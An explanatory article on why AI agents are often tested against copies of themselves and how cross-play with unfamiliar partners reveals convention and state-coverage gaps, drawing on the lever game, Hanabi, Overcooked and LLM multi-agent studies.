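# Testing AI agents against copies of themselves as a proxy for mixed agent populations

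## What a test against copies measures, and why it is common

A copy test evaluates AI agents in a pair or group where every agent is the same model or the same trained policy. To study how a language model bargains, for example, a researcher may have one instance play the buyer and another the seller. The test measures behavior in a same-model population, where all agents run on one model. Many agents will work in a mixed population, among agents that run on different models, typically from different developers. A shop's sales agent has to deal with whatever agent the customer sends. Researchers often use the copy test as a stand-in for mixed groups because mixed groups cost more to test. How well this works depends on the task and on which agents later meet.

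### Training with copies and testing with copies

In this field, an agent is a program that observes part of its surroundings and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that gives a probability to each available action, based on the history of observations and actions so far. A chess program's actions are moves. An agent built on a language model acts by writing a message or calling a software tool, and the model, its instructions and the program around it together determine its policy.

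Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. The algorithm is designed to increase the expected return, J, which is the total reward of an episode averaged over many episodes, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. When two agents share an environment, the return depends on both policies, so J(A, B) is the expected return when policy A takes the first seat and policy B the second.

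An agent learning to interact with other agents needs partners to practise with, and copies of itself are the easiest to obtain. Self-play trains an agent by having it play with or against these copies. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual form, in which one learner controls both players and improves both strategies step by step. *A Survey on Self-Play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a wider definition that also includes earlier versions of the agent as practice partners.

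Self-play is therefore a way to train, while a copy test is a way to evaluate. People confuse them partly because the literature uses "self-play" for both. A policy's "self-play score" is the return it earns when paired with a copy of itself, whatever the purpose of the pairing. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) also uses "self-play" and "mixed-play" to describe whether agents use the same learning algorithm, so two agents can be in self-play even if they share only an algorithm.

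The meaning of a score from a test against copies depends on how the agent was trained. If the agent was trained by self-play, like those Hu and colleagues later tested with strangers, the test repeats the conditions of training and measures the quantity that training was meant to increase. A high score then mainly confirms that training worked. If the agent is a language model whose training involved few other agents or none, a copy may be a kind of partner it never encountered in training. The test is then closer to a first meeting, though both partners have the same habits.

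Copies of a language model share the same weights, the numbers set by training, but a tester can give them different instructions, roles or information.

### Three kinds of game

Researchers call a situation a game if each party's result depends on the others' actions as well as its own, and they sort games by how the parties' payoffs relate.

In a common-payoff game, every party receives the same reward. For example, two people carrying a sofa down a staircase share the same result, whether or not the sofa arrives undamaged. In a zero-sum game, such as a soccer match, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Albrecht and colleagues describe a miniature version of soccer on a four-by-five grid, where the scorer receives +1 and the opponent −1. In a mixed-motive game, the parties' interests partly overlap. The buyer and seller of a used car both prefer a sale at a reasonable price to no sale,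 but every extra dollar on the price benefits the seller at the buyer's expense. The Prisoner's Dilemma is also a mixed-motive game, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy. If everyone drives on the right, no single driver gains by moving to the left. The same holds if everyone drives on the left, so this game has two equilibria. Albrecht and colleagues point out that different equilibria of the same game can yield different rewards, and that learning agents need some way to settle on the same one.

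The kind of game limits what a copy test can reveal. In a common-payoff game, the copies share one score, and a better policy can earn a higher one. In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs cancel, so every policy, however strong or weak, averages exactly zero against itself if each copy takes each seat equally often. To measure such a policy's strength, testers need other opponents. They can also estimate its exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent can win against it beyond the game's fair value. Mixed-motive games fall in between. Averaged over both seats, each copy receives half of what the pair earns together, so the test can show how large the joint gain is, but the split is always even. A model that gives away too much in bargaining can therefore score the same as one that yields nothing, provided that each model's copies reach equally good deals.

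### The cross-play matrix

Cross-play means pairing agents that were trained separately, or that run on different models, and scoring the result. Each agent is an unfamiliar partner to the other, meaning that they did not meet in training. Researchers call it zero-shot coordination when such agents must cooperate at their first meeting. Hu and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars from different manufacturers, which have to handle new traffic situations together every day without having trained together.

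A cross-play matrix has one row and one column for each agent, and each cell holds the score of one pairing. The tests against copies lie on the diagonal, and the mixed pairings lie off it. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two chess players greet each other, and the pair earns 1 if their gestures match and −1 if they do not. One policy always offers a handshake and the other always offers a fist bump.

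| | Paired with the handshake policy | Paired with the fist-bump policy |
|---|---|---|
| Handshake policy | 1 | −1 |
| Fist-bump policy | −1 | 1 |

The cross-play gap is the copy-test score minus the score with unfamiliar partners. In this table the diagonal averages 1 and the other cells average −1, so the gap is 2, the largest the game allows. Where the seats differ, because one agent moves first or sees different information, Muglich and colleagues define the cross-play score of A and B as the mean of J(A, B) and J(B, A). In games without a common payoff, each cell needs one number for each party.

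The scores on the diagonal do not constrain the rest of the matrix. If the fist-bump policy switched to a handshake whenever it saw an outstretched hand, both copy tests would still score 1, but the mixed pair's score would rise from −1 to 1 and the gap would disappear. A tester who had run only the two copy tests could not tell this case from the one in the table.

Partners can be unfamiliar to different degrees. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) separates cross-play within one training method, where partners differ only in the random seed (the number that fixes the chance events of a training run), from cross-play between methods. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) covers an intermediate case in the cooperative card game Yokai, where partners share a training method but differ in implementation details, such as the type of neural network,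 with eight seeds for each variant. Two language models from different developers are even less alike, since their training data, architecture and later tuning may all differ.

### Why copies are the default

A copy test needs access to one model and one set of instructions. A mixed test needs accounts with several providers, who may be competitors and may withdraw or change a model before anyone can repeat the experiment. It also needs prompts that every model handles properly, which are hard to write. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave a large set of models the same instructions for a two-agent task, including a fixed phrase to announce completion. They found that Cohere's command-a model sometimes used the phrase too early, but by then the experiments were too large to redo with new wording.

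Testing a model with its copy also gives a cleaner comparison. If a mixed pair fails, the fault may lie with either partner or with the combination, whereas a pair of copies leaves only one model to examine. Each model also gets a single score that fits on a leaderboard. Davidson and colleagues give a similar reason for their design. They first tested each model alone with all the information, then split the information between two copies of it. Since each copy has the same skill as the solo agent, a difference in performance comes from having to work together, "effectively isolating the collaboration capability". They call this difference the "collaboration gap". The cross-play gap instead compares a model's performance with a copy to its performance with a stranger.

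Testing agents against copies of themselves may be common mainly because it involves fewer pairs. With 32 models, there are 32 copy pairs and 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 mixed pairs, or 992 if it matters which agent speaks first. In that case, copy tests cover 32 of the 1,024 possible pairs, about 3%.

Testing a pair of agents in dialogue is expensive because an agent rereads the whole conversation before each reply. Davidson and colleagues put the average input per turn at K(T − 1)/2 tokens (word fragments, the unit providers bill by), for messages of K tokens and a dialogue of T turns. At 200 tokens a message and their limit of 50 turns, that is 4,900 tokens a turn, or 245,000 over a full-length dialogue. They ran 100 dialogues for each copy pair and at least 50 for each mixed pair. With 100 dialogues each, all 32 copy pairs take 3,200 dialogues and at most about 0.8 billion input tokens. With 50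 each, all 992 ordered mixed pairs would take 49,600 dialogues and at most about 12 billion. They warn that even their own study, which covered only some of the mixed pairs, probably costs more to replicate than many laboratories can pay.

Larger groups have many more possible compositions. Ten agents drawn from four models can form 286. This can be counted by placing the ten agents in a row with three dividers separating the models' shares. The dividers can take any 3 of the 13 positions, which gives 13 × 12 × 11 / 6 = 286. Four of these compositions are same-model groups, 54 combine exactly two models, 144 combine three, and 84 include all four. With eight models, the total rises to 19,448, of which eight are same-model groups. These figures count only how many agents run on each model. If the ten agents also have different jobs, and it matters which model does which job, four models allow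 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, assignments.

### How published tests chose their partners

Davidson and colleagues expect that independently developed agents will have to cooperate, and they observe that most studies use either copies or a small selection of different models. In their task, two agents solve a maze on a six-by-six grid. Each agent sees about half of the cells, and the two must agree on every move through ordinary conversation. The researchers paired each of the 32 models with a copy of itself. They limited the mixed pairs to selected models from five providers (Anthropic, Cohere, Google, OpenAI and xAI) "to avoid combinatorial explosions", pairing some within a provider's family and some across families. The results therefore cover every model paired with itself but only a small share of the possible mixed pairs.

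*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents only with copies of themselves. In each run, ten agents using the same model hold different pieces of information, which they can share without any loss to themselves. The main comparison took 40 runs, five for each of eight models, whereas five runs of every possible ten-agent combination of those models would have taken 97,240. Using copies suits the paper's question of whether a model's general capability predicts how well it cooperates, because that comparison needs one cooperation score per model, and a mixed group's score would not belong to any single model. The design does not show how much information a given model would share with agents unlike itself.

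Another reason developers use copies is that their own models are at hand. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a swarm of Claude instances and acknowledges that agents in the wild "presumably, won't all be Claudes".

Some recent studies mainly test copies but add a few mixed groups. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for long-running simulations of agent societies, compares five worlds of ten agents with identical rules, roles, tools and starting conditions. Four worlds each run on a single, different model, and the fifth divides its ten agents among those four models. These are 5 of the 286 possible compositions. The design can show whether a mixed world differs from same-model ones, but not which part of the mixture is responsible, because it includes only one mixture. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026),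 a study of groups that generate research ideas, first gives every agent the same model and a different persona in its prompt. An appendix then gives each of three agents a different model, to address the concern that the main findings might reflect the limits of personas within a single model. Each model keeps a fixed position, so the appendix tests only one of six possible orders. Testing all six is feasible with only three models, and *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does so for its code-writing and peer-review tasks.

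Roytburg and Ippolito (2026, *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*) observe that most studies of agent behaviour still use the same model for every agent. They built a simulated social network that mixes models, with 20 agents for two models, 30 for three and 40 for four. Each agent has a persona, and within a run each persona belongs to one model. Across runs, they rotate the models through the groups of personas so that a model's effect does not depend on which personas it received. Even this design tests few of the possible arrangements. The four-model runs use 12 of the 24 possible rotations, with two random seeds for each. Every run gives each model ten agents, which is one of the 12,341 ways to divide 40 agents among four models.

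## Conventions that copies share and strangers do not

A convention is an arbitrary rule of behaviour that works only because the other party follows it too, such as driving on the right. Agents that train by self-play pick up many such rules. A copy shares all of them, so a copy test gives full credit for a rule that perhaps no other agent follows. Researchers have measured this effect most closely in two cooperative games, one with a single move and one that takes dozens of turns.

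### The lever game

Hu and colleagues isolate the problem with a very small game. Two players who cannot communicate each pull one of ten levers. If they pull the same lever, they both receive its reward, and otherwise they receive nothing. Nine levers give a reward of 1.0 and one gives 0.9. The nine better levers are interchangeable, and the players have no shared names for them, so they cannot agree in advance on one, such as "the third from the left".

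In the simplest version of self-play, both players pull lever k with the same probability, p_k. If the reward for matching on lever k is r_k, the expected return is the sum of r_k × p_k² over the ten levers. Training starts with every probability close to 1/10, which gives a return of about (9 × 1.0 + 0.9)/100 = 0.099. The learner then raises the probabilities that improve the return fastest. For lever k, the rate of improvement is 2 × r_k × p_k, which grows with p_k because a lever gives a reward only when both players pull it.

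If the random starting values give lever 3 a probability of 0.11, slightly more than any other lever, then choosing lever 3 more often improves the expected reward fastest. Training therefore raises its probability, which increases its advantage, until both players pull lever 3 every time and earn 1.0. A second training run with a different random seed might start with a tiny lead for lever 7 and end with both players always pulling that lever. The nine levers all give the same reward, so the random starting values determine which one the players settle on.

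Each of the nine outcomes is an equilibrium and earns a perfect 1.0 in a copy test. When agents from two separate runs meet, the chance that they settled on the same lever is 1/9, so their average score is about 0.11 and the cross-play gap is about 0.89. Hu and colleagues trained self-play agents with 30 different seeds. The agents earned 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other seeds.

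An agent that reasons about the symmetry does better. It cannot tell the nine levers apart in a way that a stranger would share, so the most it can expect from choosing one of them is 1/9. The 0.9 lever is unique, so a stranger can find it by the same reasoning. Two such agents earn 0.9 whether or not they have trained together.

A copy test ranks these agents in the wrong order. The agent that pulls a 1.0 lever scores 0.1 higher than the agent that pulls the 0.9 lever when each is paired with a copy of itself, but about 0.79 lower when each is paired with separately trained agents of its own type.

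The 0.9 lever is a good choice only if enough partners reason the same way. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* that an agent trained to do well with a population of self-play agents would choose at random among the 1.0 levers. With those partners, the 0.9 lever earns nothing. If a share q of partners pull the 0.9 lever and the rest spread evenly over the other nine, the 0.9 lever earns 0.9q on average and each 1.0 lever earns (1 − q)/9. The 0.9 lever is therefore better once q exceeds about 11%.

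### Changing what training maximizes

Let A and B be policies from two independent runs of the same training method, M. Self-play looks for a policy A that maximizes J(A, A), the return with a copy. A developer whose agent will meet strangers wants a method that scores highly on a different quantity, the cross-play objective:

XP(M) = E[½ J(A, B) + ½ J(B, A)]

Here E is the average over independent runs of M. Testers estimate it by training several policies and averaging the off-diagonal cells of the cross-play matrix. A training run cannot maximize this average directly, because the stranger B comes from a different run. Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, replaces B with a relabelled version of A, which the run can produce by itself.

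The relabelling has to be a symmetry of the game, which means that it renames actions, observations and states without changing the rules or the rewards. Swapping two of the 1.0 levers is a symmetry. Swapping a 1.0 lever with the 0.9 lever is not, because the rewards would change. If φ is a symmetry, φ(A) is the policy that behaves like A under the new names. Other-Play maximizes

OP(A) = E[J(A, φ(A))]

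where E is now the average over all the symmetries, each equally likely. A policy that always pulls lever 3 scores 1/9 on this objective, because its relabelled partner pulls each of the nine levers equally often. A policy that always pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9, because no symmetry moves that lever. The best policy under self-play is therefore a poor one under Other-Play, and the only lever that self-play would never settle on, if it finds the highest return, becomes the best.

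The training program gives each agent its own random relabelling at the start of every episode. An agent then cannot benefit from a convention that depends on particular names, because its partner sees different names each time. Developers can add this step to any self-play algorithm.

Other-Play assumes that the developer knows the symmetries and supplies them, and that the partner was also trained with Other-Play. Hu and colleagues argued that if both sides use Other-Play, neither can do better by switching to another learning rule. Treutlein and colleagues found that the proof assumes, without justification, that the Other-Play objective has a single best solution.

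Other-Play can fail in a repeated lever game. Muglich and colleagues describe a version in which two agents choose among three identical levers, see each other's choice, and then choose again, scoring a point for each match. They should choose at random in the first round. If they match, they should repeat the choice, and if not, they should both move to the lever that neither pulled. This earns 4/3 points on average, since they match a third of the time in the first round and always in the second. With only two levers, agents that match in the first round can both repeat or both switch. Either rule works between copies, and no relabelling of the levers turns one into the other, so two Other-Play agents can learn different rules and fail to match when paired. Treutlein and colleagues fix this in theory by adding a function that breaks such ties in the same way for everyone. They acknowledge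 that this defeats the purpose, because strangers have had no chance to agree on the function.

### Twelve agents per method in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and earns a point for each card it places, so a perfect score is 25.

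On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. A hint names one colour or one rank and must identify every card of that colour or rank in a teammate's hand. If a teammate's first and fourth cards are blue, a player who hints blue must point out both. Each hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and the team gets a token back by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card out of order, and the game ends when no lives are left.

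Tokens are scarce, so a team does better if its hints mean more than they literally say. Two copies may have learned that "blue" also means "play your first card". The five colours are interchangeable, like the nine levers, so an agent from a separate training run may use red for that meaning or blue for something else. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to relabel the colours, and Hu and colleagues used these as the symmetries for Other-Play.

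Their base method was the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement-learning method for the game. They trained it with and without Other-Play, and with and without an extra task of predicting whether a card is playable, discardable or unknown. For each of the four combinations they trained 12 agents, using three seeds for each of four network designs. Every agent played with all 12 agents from its combination, including a copy of itself, for 10,000 games per pairing. That gives 12 copy tests and 132 mixed pairings for each combination, where the same two agents count as a different pairing depending on who moves first. The results date from 2020.

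| Method (2020) | With a copy | With the other 11 agents | Cross-play gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 21.45 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 | 8.61 |
| SAD + prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 | 6.44 |
| SAD + prediction task + Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 | 1.99 |

All four methods score within 0.16 points of one another when agents play with copies of themselves, but their cross-play scores differ by almost 20 points. Plain SAD scores slightly higher than SAD with Other-Play in the copy test, but only about a sixth as high when agents play with strangers.

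In one mismatched pair of SAD agents, one agent gave a hint about the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read it as "play your second card". Other-Play removes codes like this, which treat one colour differently from another, but not codes that treat all colours alike. The worst partner among the SAD agents with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that stays the same when the colours are relabelled. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap of more than 8 points comes from the method itself, which allows several incompatible solutions, and not from incomplete training. The prediction task also narrows the gap, by encouraging agents to act on what the hints literally reveal, which strangers can also work out.

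Hu and colleagues also tested whether the gains carry over to people. They asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with their best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The test was small, and none of the players were experts. But the self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, so scoring well with near-copies was little guarantee of scoring well with people.

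### How alike the partners are

Scores vary widely between pairs of strangers, even when both were trained with the same method. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* traces much of this variation to how similar the stranger is to the agent's training partner, which for a self-play agent is the agent itself. Similarity is the share of the stranger's decisions, in games with the agent, where the training partner would have taken the same action.

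The researchers trained ten Hanabi agents with each of three self-play algorithms and tested all 900 ordered pairings of the 30 agents. Scores rose almost linearly with the similarity between partners, with a correlation of 0.874 to 0.905 depending on the algorithm. A copy has a similarity of 1, so testing an agent against copies measures its score only at maximum similarity. To predict its score with a less similar partner, a tester needs to know how that partner behaves.

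The paper also bases a training method on the finding. After 400 rounds of ordinary self-play, the agent trains for another 100 rounds with a partner whose chosen action is replaced by a random legal one 20% of the time. This raised the average score with separately trained agents of the same type from 13.55 to 15.72 for one algorithm, from 7.70 to 11.38 for another and from 14.12 to 14.70 for SAD. It also raised scores with agents from the other algorithms by 0.9 to 2.2 points. The method requires no knowledge of symmetries. A large part of the gap remains, possibly because the method prepares the agent for a partner that mostly acts as the agent would and sometimes acts at random, whereas a stranger with another convention differs systematically.

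In these experiments, Other-Play lowered the score of SAD agents playing with one another from 14.12 to 11.35, although Hu and colleagues had found a rise from 2.52 to 15.32. The choice of partners probably explains part of the large difference between the two baselines. Hu and colleagues varied the network design as well as the seed, while agents of the same type in the 2023 experiment differed only in seed. A cross-play gap therefore depends on the partners as well as the agent, and a figure for one set of partners may not hold for another.

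Differences between implementations of the same algorithm can matter very little. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* compared Other-Play agents in the card game Yokai, after discarding 11 of its 22 implementations because their agents scored too low even with copies. Pairs that shared an implementation averaged 4.89 points, and pairs with different implementations averaged 4.85. Agents from different seeds were thus a fair substitute for agents from independent programmers who had all chosen Other-Play.

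### Closing the gap without a list of symmetries

Other-Play needs someone to list the game's symmetries, and even a complete list can leave incompatible policies, as in the two-lever game. Muglich and colleagues approach both problems by looking for a broader class called expected return symmetries. These only have to turn the best self-play policies into other policies that score equally well with their own copies, whereas ordinary symmetries have to preserve every rule of the game.

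A game in which two agents must choose the same action illustrates the difference. They receive a point immediately if both choose the first action, and one step later if both choose the second. Swapping the actions changes when the point arrives, so the swap is not an ordinary symmetry and Other-Play would ignore it. But a pair that always chooses the first action earns one point, as does a pair that always chooses the second, and agents from the two pairs fail when matched with each other. The swap is an expected return symmetry, so training against it prepares an agent for both kinds of partner.

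The agents learn these symmetries from experience. In Hanabi, each developer first trains six self-play policies, then swaps a random pair of actions and trains a network to relabel the observations so that the altered policies still score well with their own copies. The developer repeats this for 64 swaps, keeps the 11 relabellings that preserve the score best, and runs Other-Play with them instead of the 120 colour permutations. Muglich and colleagues simulated five such developers, who shared only the procedure. Their agents averaged 21.64 points with one another, while agents that used the colour permutations averaged 8.61.

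The method still relies on the partner having followed the same procedure. It fails in the two-lever game because it only searches for one-to-one relabellings of actions and observations. In one layout of Overcooked V2, a cooking game, the method raised the average score with strangers from 6.74 to 15.8 but lowered the score with copies from 162 to 28.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found a much simpler way to close the gap in two-player Hanabi. They kept ordinary self-play and only increased the entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for spreading probability more evenly over the available actions. This works against the feedback in the lever game, where a tiny early lead grows into a fixed habit. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

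Forkel and colleagues prove that, above some level of the bonus, training ends at the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy respects all the game's symmetries. The proof covers an idealized learner that stores a separate number for every possible situation and follows the exact direction of improvement. Hanabi is far too large for such a learner, so the evidence there comes from experiments. Like Muglich and colleagues, they used independent proximal policy optimization (IPPO), a standard algorithm in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment.

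| Training method, two-player Hanabi | Source | With a copy | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Muglich and colleagues | 24.04 | 4.02 |
| IPPO + Other-Play, colour permutations | Muglich and colleagues | 23.81 | 8.61 |
| IPPO + Other-Play, learned symmetries | Muglich and colleagues | 23.74 | 21.64 |
| IPPO, entropy bonus 0.01 | Forkel and colleagues | 24.51 | 15.45 |
| IPPO, entropy bonus 0.05 | Forkel and colleagues | 24.48 | 24.45 |

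The higher bonus lowers the score by 0.03 points with a copy and raises it by 9 points with a stranger. The difference is greater in larger teams. Four-player teams with the lower bonus scored 24.59 when all the agents came from one training run and 0.31 when they came from different runs. With the higher bonus, the scores were 24.34 and 24.10. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) also describes an agent trained by self-play that did about as well with separately trained agents of its own type as with copies. Self-play in Hanabi therefore does not always produce the large gaps seen in 2020.

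These conventions may be harder to avoid in other settings. In the lever game, for example, the entropy bonus does not help. A strong bonus keeps the partner's choices spread almost evenly over all ten levers, so a 1.0 lever earns about 0.10 and the 0.9 lever about 0.09. The agent therefore still prefers the nine levers on which strangers cannot coordinate. Forkel and colleagues give a similar example, in which one agent sees a cat or a dog and the other must guess which it is. The first agent can send a free signal whose meaning is arbitrary, or reveal the animal and take a penalty. If the penalty is 3 points, a high bonus leads agents to reveal. If it is 8, revealing is still the best policy for strangers, but the agents learn to give up and take a small consolation reward. In Yokai, the gap closed only when the bonus was so high that the agents could no longer learn to play well.

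### Partners who already have conventions

In most of these experiments the stranger comes from the same training method as the agent, but people who play Hanabi regularly bring conventions of their own. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built a standard test of how well agents play with such people. They collected 147,621 games from a website whose players follow a published family of strategies, and trained agents called "human proxies" to imitate those players. They then improved the proxies through self-play, with a penalty for drifting from the human style. In the two-player game, the proxies correctly predict a person's next action 63% of the time. The test has not yet been checked against games with live players, which the paper calls the ultimate validation.

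Agents trained with each method played 1,000 two-player games with the proxies. Plain self-play agents averaged 10.16 points and Other-Play agents 13.91. The proxies scored 22.76 with one another, so Other-Play closed less than a third of the gap between self-play and that score. Its symmetries cover only the names of the colours, but many of the conventions that the website's players share concern other things, such as which card a hint is about.

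The best result without human data was 21.04, from off-belief learning. This method trains an agent to interpret its partner's past actions as if a fixed, known rule had produced them. At the first stage that rule is random choice, so a hint carries only its literal meaning, and later stages build on this. For the original agents of this type, trained to the same stage, Forkel and colleagues list scores of 24.10 with a copy and 23.76 with one another. The loss is 0.34 points when the stranger was trained by the same method and about 3 points when the stranger plays like a person.

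The other way to close the gap is to learn the partner's conventions from records of its play. Dizdarević and colleagues trained agents to cooperate with an imitation of human players. When the imitation was built from the 1,858 two-player games they released publicly, the agent scored 19.41, less than off-belief learning achieved without any human games. When it was built from the full collection of about 100,000 two-player games, the agent scored 22.59, almost as high as the proxies themselves.

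## Situations that copies never create

An agent can fail with an unfamiliar partner even when their conventions don't conflict. A policy learns what to do only in the situations that come up during training, and in self-play those are the situations that copies create for each other. If both copies always leave spare plates on the same counter, neither learns what to do when the plates are somewhere else, and the agent may stop working when a new partner moves them. A copy test hardly tests state coverage, the share of possible situations an agent has met in training, because the copies recreate situations they already know.

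### Overcooked and the 2019 study

Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery earns both cooks 20 points. At every step a cook can move one cell, stand still or use whatever is in front of it.

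The study used five kitchens, which became the standard set. In Cramped Room, the cooks share a tiny space and easily collide. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook has a separate area that suits a different job. Coordination Ring is a narrow loop that works if both cooks go clockwise or both go counterclockwise. Forced Coordination puts the ingredients in one room and the pots in the other, so neither cook can make soup alone. Counter Circuit is a longer loop around a central counter, where passing onions across the counter is faster than carrying them around it.

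Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing, with 12 to 17 usable games for each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a model on each half to imitate the players. One model served as a training partner and the other stood in for a person during testing, so no agent was tested with a partner it had trained with. They then compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of three, and agents that started in self-play and then practised with the first imitation model.

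The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with themselves but much worse with the human stand-in. They struggled to match even the model trained only to imitate people. The agents trained with that imitation model did considerably better.

A test with 60 people, each playing with one type of agent, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The agents trained with the imitation model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in two. Their overall advantage over self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06) until the researchers removed 41 games in which people seemed not to be cooperating (p = 0.01). Carroll and colleagues guess that the difference was smaller because people learned to work around the self-play agents, which the stand-in could not do.

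Two failures of self-play agents with human partners look quite different. In Coordination Ring, the agents expected traffic to flow in one direction, a convention their human partners didn't share, and kept colliding with people until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the agents used only the top pot. When a person filled the bottom pot, the agent waited by the top one for a soup that never came. The partners didn't need to agree on a pot, since either would do, but the agent had not learned to use the bottom one.

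Carroll and colleagues considered whether practising with the imitation model might help simply because it behaves more erratically than a trained agent and so exposes the learner to more situations. They thought this was unlikely to fully explain their results, partly because the score of a planning program that computes a good move from any situation also dropped sharply with the human stand-in. That drop occurred largely because the program assumed its partner would move as efficiently as possible. They nonetheless allowed that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the loss, and they proposed training one agent on many different kitchens.

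### Practising with a pool of partners

The first widely adopted remedy kept the kitchen fixed and varied the partners. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call it Fictitious Co-Play. They first train 32 agents separately by self-play, changing only the random seed, and save three versions of each: one from the start of training that acts almost at random, one that earns half the final reward, and the finished agent. A new agent then trains with all 96 saved versions. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to do all the adapting.

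The 32 seeds produce partners with different conventions, and the earlier versions add partners with different levels of skill. To test the effect of varied skill, the researchers also trained agents with only the 32 finished partners. Scores are soup deliveries per game.

| Test partner | Trained with all 96 versions | Trained with finished partners only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human players | 10.6 | 4.7 |
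| New self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Agents acting at random | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The fully trained partners already offer a range of conventions, but leaving out the weaker versions cut the agent's score with the imitation of human players by more than half. Weak partners probably help because they leave the kitchen in conditions that two skilled cooks never produce. They may also teach the agent to compensate for a slow teammate. Strouse and colleagues noticed that people stand still for much of the game, which agents trained by self-play rarely see a partner do.

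Then 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with a mix of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play, in a jointly trained population or with an imitation of human play, and people preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent as a partner. It also used the two pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one.

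Fictitious Co-Play covers only the situations that its pool of partners creates, and those partners all pursue the same reward. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a kitchen where tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup, so every partner in the pool learns to cook onions. When a person who dislikes onions collects tomatoes, the agent spoils the soup. A larger pool of the same kind would not fix this. Strouse and colleagues found that the agent's score with a model imitating human players improved little beyond 32 partners, and they warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large pool.

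### OvercookedV2

Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, measured how much of the Overcooked gap state coverage could explain. They first played with the trained agents Carroll and colleagues had put online. Even in Cramped Room, the agents made no real progress once a person placed plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion, although they had learned how to do every remaining step.

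The researchers trained ten agents for each kitchen by ordinary self-play, where every game starts from the same position, and another ten with varied starting positions. Ten times during training, they had every agent play with every other, saved every tenth situation, and then started each new training game from a saved situation chosen at random. The agents had the same total amount of practice and still practised only with copies of themselves, so no two of them could develop a convention by playing together.

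| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: with a copy | With the other agents | Gap | Varied starts: with a copy | With the other agents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 2 | 259 | 255 | 4 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 0 | 277 | 276 | 1 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 118 | 269 | 198 | 71 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 61 | 200 | 193 | 8 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 104 | 184 | 140 | 44 |

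Two kitchens had almost no gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers to begin with. Varied starts removed nearly all of the gap in Forced Coordination, more than half in Counter Circuit, and only about 40% in Coordination Ring. The reduction was smaller in Coordination Ring partly because the agents also got better with copies. Their average with strangers there more than doubled, to 198, only 16 points below what ordinary self-play agents scored with copies.

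A sizeable gap remained only in the two kitchens where cooks can circulate in either direction. This is what one would expect if varied starts fixed poor coverage but did not resolve disagreement about which direction to take.

Gessler and colleagues conclude that the old Overcooked benchmark mostly measures state coverage, the range of situations an agent has met in training. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, so a sufficiently general agent can tell from the current situation what to do, without a message from its partner. Most of the kitchens also have few good strategies for partners to disagree about. The researchers therefore question earlier methods supported only by Overcooked results. Fictitious Co-Play, for example, may have done well there largely by widening state coverage.

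The conclusion may be slightly too strong, because all ten agents drew their starting positions from the same collection, taken from games among those ten agents. This may have nudged them towards similar habits, and it showed each agent in advance the situations its later test partners would create. An agent that meets an unfamiliar partner has neither advantage.

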